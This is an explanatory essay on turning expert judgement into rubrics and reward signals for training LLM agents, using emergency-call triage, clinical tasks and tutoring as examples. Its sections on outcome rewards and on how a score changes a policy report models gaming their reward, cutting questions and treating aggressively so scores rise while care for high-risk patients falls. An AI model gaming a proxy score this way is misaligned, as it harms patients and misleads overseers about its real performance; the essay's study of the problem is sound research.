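# Turning Expert Judgement into Objectives and Rubrics for LLM Agents

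## From an expert's judgement to an agent's objective

An LLM agent is a large language model that takes a series of actions, such as asking a question, calling a software tool or placing an order, where each action affects the model's next input. One common way to improve an agent is to have it attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In mathematics and programming, attempts are easy to score because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code. Much professional work has no such check. Other dispatchers have views on whether a dispatcher asked the right questions before sending an ambulance, but much of what they know has never been written down. Turning expert judgement into an objective means converting those views into something a training algorithm can use, such as a list of criteria,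 a formula that yields a number, or a set of recorded examples.

### One emergency call

Suppose an agent answers emergency calls, and a woman tells it only that her eighty-year-old husband has sudden, severe pain in his abdomen. The agent can ask whether he is awake and breathing normally, when the pain began, whether he is sweating, and whether a doctor has ever found an aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of an artery). Each answer narrows the possibilities, but asking takes time, so at some point the agent has to stop and set the priority of the ambulance.

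Most abdominal pain is not an emergency, but occasionally it means that an aneurysm of the aorta, the body's main artery, has ruptured. Overall mortality from a rupture is around 80 to 90% (van den Dries, Dongelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Characteristics of patients with ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm*). An agent assessing the pain faces a sequential decision. It chooses what to ask, when it knows enough, and what to do, and its early choices determine what information it has later. Murphy and Saenz (2026) call such tasks "ask-to-commit" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*.

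Sending the fastest and best-equipped crew to every call would not solve the problem, because it would leave fewer ambulances for other callers. *Safety of Tiered-Dispatch for 911 Calls for Abdominal Pain* (Abramson, Sanko and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 33,267 such calls in Los Angeles and found seven patients who needed resuscitation, defibrillation or help with their airway before reaching hospital. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints* cites studies in which over-triage, meaning an emergency response to someone who does not need one, already ranges from 23.4% to 78%. The paper links over-triage to longer response times and fewer free crews.

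### Why the ending does not settle the matter

Scoring an agent only on the priority it sets can reward a poor procedure that happened to lead to the right choice. Van den Dries and colleagues studied recordings of 20 calls to Dutch out-of-hours doctors' services in which the patient later died of a ruptured aneurysm and nobody handling the call had considered one. Eight of the 20 patients got a high urgency level, so someone who graded only for high urgency would count those calls as successes. But 30 of 80 comparison callers of similar age, the same sex and the same main complaint also got one. That is nearly the same share, which suggests that for many of the eight the urgency had little to do with the rupture. The nurses may have picked up something, since three of the 20, and none of the 80, got the level that brings an ambulance or a doctor within 15 minutes. In 14 of the 20 calls,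 it was unclear from the recording whether the patient had a history of aneurysm.

Training can produce the same pattern. In one of Murphy and Saenz's simulated tasks, a small medical language model chooses how intensively to treat a patient with a blood thinner, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. After training on the final result alone, the model scored better on patients at high risk of clots, but the share of attempts in which it asked only one question rose from 74% to 91%. Murphy and Saenz inspected the attempts and attributed the improvement to aggressive treatment based on little information. A model that treats nearly every patient intensively will be right about those who need it. The result comes from a single training run, with six high-clot-risk patients in the test set, so it illustrates the failure but is weak evidence of how common it is.

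A call can also end badly when the dispatcher follows a good procedure. Abramson and colleagues listened to the seven Los Angeles calls and found that dispatchers had followed the protocol in five of them. In one of those five, the spouse of an 80-year-old man reported that he had sudden, terrible pain, and he later needed resuscitation. Under the protocol, a patient with abdominal pain who is awake and breathing normally gets the nearest ambulance with a basic crew, if one is within three miles. That rule looks defensible given how rare the emergencies were. An algorithm that penalised every call with a bad outcome would push the agent towards sending advanced crews to everybody.

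The same call could also be read as compliance with a procedure that was itself missing something. Sudden onset in an old man might worry an experienced clinician whatever the protocol allows, and six of the seven patients were over 65. Deciding what counts as good procedure already requires judgement. The data cannot settle which reading is right, partly because the study had no hospital outcomes and so could not count patients who deteriorated later.

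### The terms

A trajectory is the full record of one episode, including every observation and action from the caller's first words to the ambulance priority. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy consists of the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text, given the call so far. Training changes those probabilities. A demonstration is a record of an expert doing the task, which a model can learn from by imitation.

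The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. An outcome reward scores only how the episode ended, while a process reward scores steps along the way. Murphy and Saenz use an outcome reward but subtract 0.03 for each question. The chosen action has a set value for each possible condition of the patient. If the agent asks three questions and then chooses an action worth 0.90, the reward is 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

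Where no formula of that kind is available, the reward can come from a rubric: a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader scores a response or a whole trajectory. "Asks when the pain began" could be one criterion for the emergency call. The grader is the person or language model that applies the rubric, and papers also write "judge" or "verifier". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formal version. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w* and a test *c* that returns 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

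$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They point out that checking a mathematical answer against the known solution is a special case of grading with a rubric, where the rubric has a single criterion. Rubrics are attractive for training because the methods that work for mathematics can then be used in other domains, provided someone can write the criteria.

### How a score changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. A language model draws each piece of text from a range of possibilities, so the same opening words from the caller can lead to quite different calls. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes use of that variation. The model attempts the same case several times (eight in Murphy and Saenz's experiments, 16 in those of Gunjal and colleagues), and each attempt gets a score. The gap between that score and the group's average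 gives the attempt's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text from above-average attempts more probable and the text from below-average attempts less so.

Nobody tells the model what it did well, so GRPO can only strengthen things the model already does some of the time. Murphy and Saenz tested this by removing every high-risk patient from the demonstrations that one model learned from. That model never chose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to strengthen. Plain GRPO also pushes every step of a trajectory in the same direction. If a call scores well, it reinforces a question that revealed nothing as much as the question that revealed the sudden onset. Working out how much each step contributed is the problem of credit assignment.

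### The score as a stand-in

In this kind of training, the expert's judgement affects the policy only through the score. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the expert wants, and the algorithm trains the policy to raise that score.

Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task, which covers chest and abdominal complaints, shows how far a score can diverge from expert judgement even when the formula looks sensible. Because they built the simulator, they could compute the best possible procedure exactly, and it gathers 3.9 findings per patient on average. Plain GRPO raised the model's average score from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, but it also cut the average number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, and the score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. In one simulated case of abdominal pain, the best procedure gathers four findings and then starts emergency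 treatment, whereas the trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the size of that drop means little. Their rarity also explains how the average could rise while their score fell, since two patients in 60 barely affect an average. A clinician would give them more weight. Raising the measured score while the quality behind it stays flat or falls is usually called "gaming" or "reward hacking".

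A more careful formula would narrow the gap but not remove it, because the answer key is itself somebody's judgement. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* had 53 Swedish call-takers handle simulated calls for which an expert panel had agreed on the correct priority. The call-takers matched the panel in 54% of calls under one protocol and 48% under the other. The call-takers may have been wrong about half the time, the protocols may have been poor, or the panel may have settled on answers that competent people would dispute.

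A later, better-informed assessment can be an unfair answer key, because it draws on information the original judge didn't have. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta and colleagues, 2025) compared dispatch priorities with what paramedics concluded at the scene, and found over-triage above 90% for abdominal pain. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) replied in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* that the study had merged three different priority levels into one "urgent" category, and that a patient who sounds at risk on the telephone may prove stable when examined. They are stewards of the protocol and have an interest in defending it, but their second objection still seems right, because a dispatcher has only the information a telephone provides.

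### The chain from expert to agent

Getting from an experienced dispatcher to a trained agent takes eight pieces of work, and something can go missing in each.

1. Elicit the judgement, by interviewing experts or watching them work. They leave out what they do without being able to describe it.
2. Write it down as criteria, constraints or demonstrations. Cues that resist a yes-or-no wording drop out.
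3. Settle disagreements between experts. A vote or an average can bury a minority that was right.
4. Choose whose priorities count. Professional norms can displace what the patient or the community would have wanted.
5. Supply a counterpart to practise on, often a language model playing the caller. It may be calmer and more forthcoming than a frightened person.
6. Grade the attempts. A grader can mistake the manner of a careful call for the substance.
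7. Divide the credit among the steps. Idle questions can get as much of it as the decisive one.
8. Check the result against experts and real outcomes. A check that reuses the training rubric cannot expose what the rubric omits.

Information lost at one step is rarely recovered later. In the Dutch recordings, 15 of the 20 callers with a missed rupture voiced concern, against 20 of the 80 comparison callers, one of the clearest differences van den Dries and colleagues found. Although they report that nurses already raise the urgency when a caller sounds worried, they judged concern too subjective to become a fixed item in the Dutch triage software. That decision is reasonable for the software, but an agent rewarded only on the software's items would get no credit for noticing the worry, however good its grader. Textbook signs are not a safe substitute, because perhaps 25 to 50% of patients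 with a rupture show the standard triad, according to *Initial signs in patients with ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Bergmark, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2024).

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on this chain comes from clinical work, largely because medicine has many reference answers and HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 medical prompts and tested them on HealthBench. Their models give single responses, however, and never have to decide what to ask next. Murphy and Saenz study that decision, but with synthetic patients and with values for each action that no clinical expert has validated.

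Dispatch supplies much less. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published since January 2021, of which two used large language models and none used reinforcement learning. The real number is higher, because the review left out preprints and conference papers, where much computer science is published. Getting data is one obstacle, since emergency calls contain health details, locations and the words of bystanders. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) worked around this by having one language model play both dispatcher and caller in 100 synthetic calls. Four physicians rated the calls highly, but their ratings cannot show how the simulated dispatcher would cope with a real caller.

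Dispatch centres also already have written protocols, which probably steers engineers towards encoding the protocol instead of training on experts' judgement. In *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and Ma (2025) turned call-taking rules into logical checks and applied them to 1,701 real calls in Nashville, all handled by human call-takers. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that has a language model work through the telephone guidelines nurses use. The system reached the right decision in 95% of 566 synthetic scenarios, against 47% for a language model without the guidelines. The scenarios were designed to test specific guideline questions, which favours a system that follows the guideline. Each scenario also began from an intake note, so neither system had to get the facts from a caller.

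Urban planning, or deciding where to put a city's housing, roads and services, is even harder to learn from. A wrong ambulance priority can become apparent within the hour, but the faults of a poor land-use plan may take a decade to appear, and residents may never agree that the plan was poor.

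## What experts can and cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Similarly, a nurse who grows uneasy during a call can report that something felt wrong, and perhaps that the wife sounded frightened, but she may struggle to give a rule that a colleague could apply to the next caller.

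The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by where it comes from. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on two of his categories. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns from the physical world, such as how hard to press with a scalpel. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in that group. Collins and Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter. Nobody can write a fixed rule for that, because the group keeps revising what counts as genuine.

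An agent on the phone needs little somatic knowledge, but it does need to know what counts as a worried caller or a reasonable delay. That knowledge is largely collective, and adding criteria may not do much to convey it. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and still disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

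Experts leave out some of what they know because practice has made it automatic. They once reasoned through the steps, but when asked about them, they now report only the conclusion. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, call this by its established name, the "expert blind spot". Someone can often recover this knowledge by asking the right question.

### Four ways of asking

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks questions prepared in advance and the expert explains step by step how they decide. For abdominal pain, the interviewer might ask a dispatcher what she asks first and which answers would lead her to send an ambulance. The expert's answers are orderly and easy to compare with those of other experts. But they cover only what the interviewer thought to ask, and a dispatcher may describe the official protocol instead of what she actually does.

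In the think-aloud method, the expert does the task and voices each thought as it comes. This captures the order of the thoughts, and the hesitations and false starts that the expert would leave out of a later account. But experts don't voice steps that have become automatic. A dispatcher also can't narrate her reasoning while talking to a frightened caller, so she would have to do it with a recorded or simulated call, where less is at stake.

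Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The expert recalls a real, unusual incident, and the interviewer goes back through it with semi-structured probes. The probes are meant to bring out how the expert told similar situations apart, what made a case seem typical, and which cues were critical (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989, *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*). An interviewer might ask a dispatcher what she noticed before raising a call's priority, and how an ordinary call about stomach pain would have sounded.

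Interviews of this kind produce cues that can serve as a starting point for a rubric. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports 41 cues, including a group of "emotive" ones, from interviews with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. The interviews can also produce results too coarse for grading. A University of Otago team that included Sallis (1996) used the method at Sydney's ambulance co-ordination centre and identified five goals, among them "situation awareness" and "speedy response". These goals were adequate for designing screen displays, which was the team's purpose, but a grader could not score a call on them without knowing what a dispatcher does to achieve each one. The method also relies on the expert's memory of an incident whose outcome they already know. Routine calls, which make up most of the work, get little attention.

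The critical decision method belongs to a broader family of methods called cognitive task analysis. In the version that surgical educators use, the expert first describes a procedure unaided. The interviewer then prompts for missing actions and decisions, and an analyst turns the interviews into a detailed task list. The list is more complete than an unaided description, but it takes a lot of work to produce and still leaves out anything that none of the experts could put into words.

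### How many steps experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The study compared their teaching with a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, drawn up through cognitive task analysis with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

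In interviews afterwards, the same three experts described an average of 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it. A good part of what they first left out was therefore not tacit in Polanyi's sense, since they could describe it when asked. The average expert still left out about a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview several people.

An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the femoral artery. Four described it from memory, and five had instruments and visual aids to hand. The unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The tenth surgeon went through cognitive task analysis and gave a description about 70% more complete and accurate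 than the others, though that comparison relies on a single surgeon.

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state as a general rule that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. I would not apply that number to dispatch. The two surgical studies together cover only 12 surgeons describing two procedures without prompting, and the 73% in the cricothyrotomy study is a share of only five decision steps. The studies also measure omissions against a list built from interviews, which can't contain anything that nobody managed to say, so the percentages cover only what one expert leaves out and others can supply.

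The evidence that a fuller list produces better performance is also weaker than it looks. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe accept that teaching based on cognitive task analysis consistently beats experts' unaided explanations, but point out that earlier studies changed the design of the lesson along with its content, so some of the benefit may have come from better lesson design.

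### What the builders of expert systems ran into

Engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build programs that reasoned like specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and converted the answers into IF–THEN rules, which the program applied to new cases. Extracting the knowledge was slow and unreliable, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) attributes it to judgements that depend on perceptual distinctions and context, which experts may be unable to fully put into words.

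Those engineers needed the expert to say what mattered, and then they needed somebody to state it precisely enough for a program to check. An expert might say "The caller sounds more frightened than the story warrants," but that was too imprecise for a program to check. A language model acting as grader can at least attempt to apply such a sentence, so precision is now much less of an obstacle, but it is still hard for experts to say what matters.

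Zou and Xu propose a new way to address this problem, in which the expert talks through a decision with someone whose job is to be sceptical. The questioner knows enough about the field to follow but not enough to take the expert's shortcuts for granted. The most demanding question changes a premise that the expert relied on without stating it. For example, the questioner might ask a dispatcher, "Suppose she had used the same words, but calmly. Would you still have sent the ambulance?" Zou and Xu then edit the transcript into written examples of reasoning for training a language model, and estimate that an hour of talk yields 10 to 20 examples.

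Zou and Xu's test was limited. They served as the two participants themselves, and compared 20 pieces of reasoning about detective fiction drawn from their dialogues with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models scored each piece from 1 to 5. The dialogues scored far higher on natural reasoning (4.80 against 1.30), but the scoring guide defined this as visible hesitation and self-correction, which favoured edited speech over polished prose. The two sets scored about the same (2.85 and 2.88) on making unstated premises explicit, which is the purpose of the exercise. The solo pieces were denser in information. The idea is reasonable but remains mostly untested, because Zou and Xu did not train a model on either set in this experiment.

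### Inferring the knowledge from what experts do

Every method described so far asks experts to describe their own work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a language model records of experts at work and had it write the description instead. The records came from online mathematics tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades. Each contained a conversation up to a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given.

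An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their answers into three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues used these steps as the guidance that experts could articulate. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 of the conversations. In one version the model could structure its answer freely, and in another it had to produce three steps. In a third version, it received no conversations and relied on its training alone.

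For the preregistered experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned each to one of the four kinds of guidance or to none. Each novice answered five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the average from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake. A positive number means the expert scored higher.

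| Guidance given to the novices | Novices | Expert's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| Experts' own account | 87 | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| Model, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| Model, with conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| Model, with conversations, free structure | 91 | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

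Novices with the free-structure guidance scored 0.517 points higher than those with the experts' own account (p < 0.01). Most of the advantage was in caring (0.818 points), and the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness. The intervals are too wide to show that novices with the free-structure guidance scored as well as the experts.

One reason is how the guidance was written. The model's free-structure version had eight steps, the second of which was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, while the experts' framework included encouragement as one option in a long list. Around 60% of replies from the free-structure group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with around 40% in the group whose guidance came from the model without conversations. Cho and colleagues suspect that the position and concreteness of such steps mattered. That seems right,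 and it means the experiment compared step-by-step instructions with a list of options, as well as two sources of knowledge.

Expert teachers can presumably also put advice like "praise the effort" into words. In a companion study where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, Cho and colleagues tried general tips on correcting students from two college teaching sites. The tips did about as well overall as the guidance inferred from conversations, but the inferred guidance produced replies that scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher on usefulness. That difference is better evidence that the model had picked up something particular to teaching mathematics.

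In the companion study, the inferred guidance also scored 0.246 points higher than the experts' own account, and GPT-4o's replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' actual replies. The imitations could be better than the originals, but the scoring may instead reward style. Ratings from eight experienced human tutors correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, but at only 0.54 for usefulness.

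In the companion study, guidance inferred from conversations still ranked above the experts' own account when a different model did the scoring, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole procedure. With those two models, though, it was not significantly better than guidance the model wrote without seeing any conversations, which weakens the claim that the improvement came from expert behaviour. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' own account ranked higher. These results all concern a single reply after four turns of conversation, and an agent's judgement about when to stop asking questions may be harder to infer from records.

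### Measuring what written criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a judgement would escape any set of written criteria, a question that better instructions for novices don't settle. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million recorded human judgements and set up 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a short story received. Each task involves judging a text, with no sequence of actions, and none is clinical or concerns dispatch.

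Each task had three predictors. The first used only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether a software change passes its tests. The second added scores from a language model that graded against written criteria. The third, the full model, learned directly from the texts and the judgements, with the criterion scores as extra input, so nobody had to put the standards it learned into words.

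They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the difference between the full model and the predictor that uses programs and written criteria:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}$$

Dividing the gap between the full model's AUC and the criteria's AUC by AUC<sub>full</sub> − 0.5 gives the share of the predictable preference that the criteria miss. For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The gap is 0.127, so the criteria miss 0.127 / 0.292, or about 43%, of the predictable preference.

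| Domain | Share of predictable preference that written criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Creative writing, academic peer review | 34–39%, with some single tasks above 40% |
| Software | at most about 15% overall; 8–28% across tasks |
| Mathematics | at most about 15% overall; 8–26% across tasks |
| Law, journalism | at most about 15% overall |
| Humour | about 15% for votes on jokes |

The size of the gap also depended on who was judging. Choices by expert curators, such as prize juries, were the easiest to capture in criteria, and community votes were the hardest. Gaps tended to widen with the number of people behind each decision (correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with collective tacit knowledge, but they claim only that the gap remains after accounting for the other explanations they tested.

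### Other explanations for the gap

On the story task, finding more criteria would probably help little. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. The estimate comes from a method ecologists use to count animals. If new searches mostly turn up criteria already on the list, few remain to be found. The method assumes that valuable criteria tend to be found early, so it could miss a rare but powerful one.

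Clumsy wording or a weak grader could also produce a gap. Spangher and colleagues estimate that perfecting the wording would add at most 0.05 to the AUC and an ideal grader at most 0.031. They report that the criteria still fall short of the full model in every case, and that combining the criteria differently made no difference. I find this convincing for stories, but less so for tasks like predicting which comments on proposed regulations get an answer, where the whole gap is only 0.02 to 0.03.

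More worryingly, the full model may have learned irrelevant features, such as the time of day people posted. Spangher and colleagues searched for such features and removed or corrected for the ones they found, which lowered the full model's AUC on the story task by about 0.05. A language model did part of that audit and could have missed some.

Language models proposed the study's criteria, with help from a large collection of human-written ones, and nobody asked an editor why one story was better than another. The gap therefore depends on what criteria those models could find and apply. A good interviewer might have narrowed it, but the surgeons' omissions suggest that editors left to write their own criteria would have done worse.

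### Choosing by the written criteria

The gap affects which text gets picked. Spangher and colleagues tested the full model and the criteria on cases where people had chosen among competing texts. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model's top choice matched people's choices more often than the criteria's did. When the two disagreed on academic citations, the full model matched people's choices 4.4 times as often as the criteria did.

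The next test was for something like Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Three language models wrote 18 candidate responses to each prompt, and both predictors ranked them. The response that the full model ranked first landed on average around the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, whereas the one that the criteria ranked first reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting by the written criteria therefore lost more of the unwritten preference than selecting by the full model lost on the criteria. In fiction, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice.

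The likely reason for the asymmetry is that the full model accounts for most of what the criteria reward, but the criterion scores don't reflect qualities the criteria omit. The asymmetry is also partly a product of the design, because the criterion scores are among the full model's inputs. No human judged the generated texts, and Spangher and colleagues left an actual training run to future work. The experiment shows the direction in which a rubric might shift a model, but provides little evidence of how large the shift would be.

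The result about expert curators is mildly encouraging for dispatch, because a few senior reviewers judging calls are more like a prize jury than a crowd of voters. But this is a guess based on fiction and peer review. A dispatch centre with enough reviewed calls could test it by training one model on the reviewers' verdicts and another on the rubric scores alone, then comparing how well each predicts verdicts on new calls.

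## Writing expert judgement as a rubric or checklist

The best-known example of writing expert judgement as a rubric is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). That is roughly ten criteria per conversation.

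Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Most of the physicians' criteria apply to only one conversation each. If a user described sudden abdominal pain in an old man, one criterion might be "Advises calling an ambulance now" and another "Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes". The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points according to how much it mattered, with negative points for things a good reply avoids.

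A language model, GPT-4.1, grades each criterion in a separate request, as *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes, and answers "met" or "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, though the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. That comparison covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so it is weaker evidence for how well GPT-4.1 grades the thousands of criteria specific to a single conversation. *When Rubrics Fail* also compared several grading models and found that the same pair of answers could be a tie according to one model and a win according to another.

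### Wording a criterion

A criterion has to mean the same thing to the grader as it did to the expert. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubric writers check this at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data and so has an interest in showing that the method works. Before drafting any criteria, the writer reads several models' answers to a task and restates what the user wants and why. The writer then grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the grading model agrees. If it doesn't, the writer looks for an ambiguity in the criterion and rewrites it. Finally, the writer edits the sample answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too.

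One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration. The grading model flagged "his heart", so the author had to specify what counted as poetic alliteration.

The same test would work for an emergency call. An author could take a transcript in which the agent asks about breathing, delete the question and see whether the verdict changes. A harder case is a caller who begins by saying that her husband is awake and talking normally. The agent doesn't need to ask whether he is awake, but a grader applying "Asks whether the patient is awake" literally would mark it down for not asking. Rewording the criterion as "Establishes whether the patient is awake" avoids the problem.

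Rubric writers also have to decide how much to put in one criterion. The usual advice is to test one thing at a time, but Mehta and colleagues recommend making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful, because an answer can earn marks for fragments and still get the substance wrong. On that view, consciousness and breathing belong in one criterion, since a dispatcher needs to know both to rule out an immediate threat to life. The onset and character of the pain could be two criteria.

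### From verdicts to a score

Once the grader has answered every criterion, a formula combines the verdicts. The basic formula, which divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight, needs an extra term when some weights are negative. Let *g* be the grader's verdict, 1 for met and 0 for not met, so that a 1 on a negative criterion means the agent committed the error. The normalised score is

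$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j g_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-g_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

The agent earns a positive criterion's weight by doing what the criterion describes, and a negative criterion's weight by avoiding it. Dividing the weight earned by the total weight puts every score between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics are comparable.

Gunjal and colleagues get the same result from the basic formula by wording errors positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and giving them positive weights. This depends on wording every error that way. Their published example about treating acidosis words one error as "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. With a positive weight on that item, a grader that read it literally would reward the omission.

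Consider four ways of handling the call about the eighty-year-old man. The table shows the points each call earns.

| Criterion | Weight | Call A | Call B | Call C | Call D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks consciousness and breathing first | +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks about onset and character of pain | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives instructions for the wait | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Confirms the address | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
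| Sets low priority with a danger sign unexplored | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Score** | | **13/15** | **6/15** | **10/15** | **9/15** |

Call A is good and lacks only the instructions, and Call B is clearly poor, but the weighted sum ranks the other two in the wrong order. In Call C, the agent does everything on the list but, after hearing that the pain came on suddenly, never asks about an aneurysm and sets a low priority. In Call D, the agent checks that the man is awake and breathing and sends a fast crew without asking anything else. Call D is far from ideal, since the agent doesn't even confirm the address, but it is safer than Call C. Call D scores lower because a weighted sum lets an agent make up for a dangerous decision with enough minor courtesies.

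If these four calls formed one GRPO group, their average score would be 9.5/15. Call C is just above it and Call D just below, so training would make the dangerous call more likely and the safe one less likely.

Call D overtakes Call C if the error's weight is raised above 6. To guarantee that no call with the error can beat a call without it, the weight must exceed 10, the sum of all the positive weights. But at 11, an agent that sends the fastest crew to everyone and asks nothing would score 11/21, ahead of Call C's 10/21. That policy is better for this patient than Call C, but it would soon leave the service without ambulances. The alternative is to take the error out of the sum and treat it as a hard constraint that points earned elsewhere cannot offset.

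Other ways of adding up the verdicts don't remove the difficulty. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) subtracts points for errors, divides by the sum of the positive weights and raises any negative result to zero. Calls A to D would then score 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The floor at zero also hides differences among the worst calls. An agent that commits the error and does nothing right scores zero, and so does one that commits it after checking the man's breathing, because 4 − 5 is negative.

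Under a stricter rule, a call passes only if it meets every criterion. All four calls would fail, and GRPO would learn nothing from them because it learns from differences within a group. This happens often with long rubrics. Mehta and colleagues use 10 to 40 criteria per task, and in June 2026 the best model on their benchmark met all of them in only 40.4% of tasks. They therefore use partial credit in training.

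### One overall grade

The grader can also read the whole rubric and give a single grade. A grader that understood the emergency call might judge that the low priority undermines everything else in Call C, without anyone having to find the right weight. But nobody could trace that grade to particular criteria, and the grader might treat the next such call differently.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the first, the grader judged each criterion separately, and a formula weighted essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and errors at 0.9. In the second, the grader received all the criteria with their labels and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating produced the strongest results. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but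 brittle and hard to tune.

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They compared it with a model trained on overall ratings from a grader with no rubric. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement would turn a score of 24 into about 31. The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly. The much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem.

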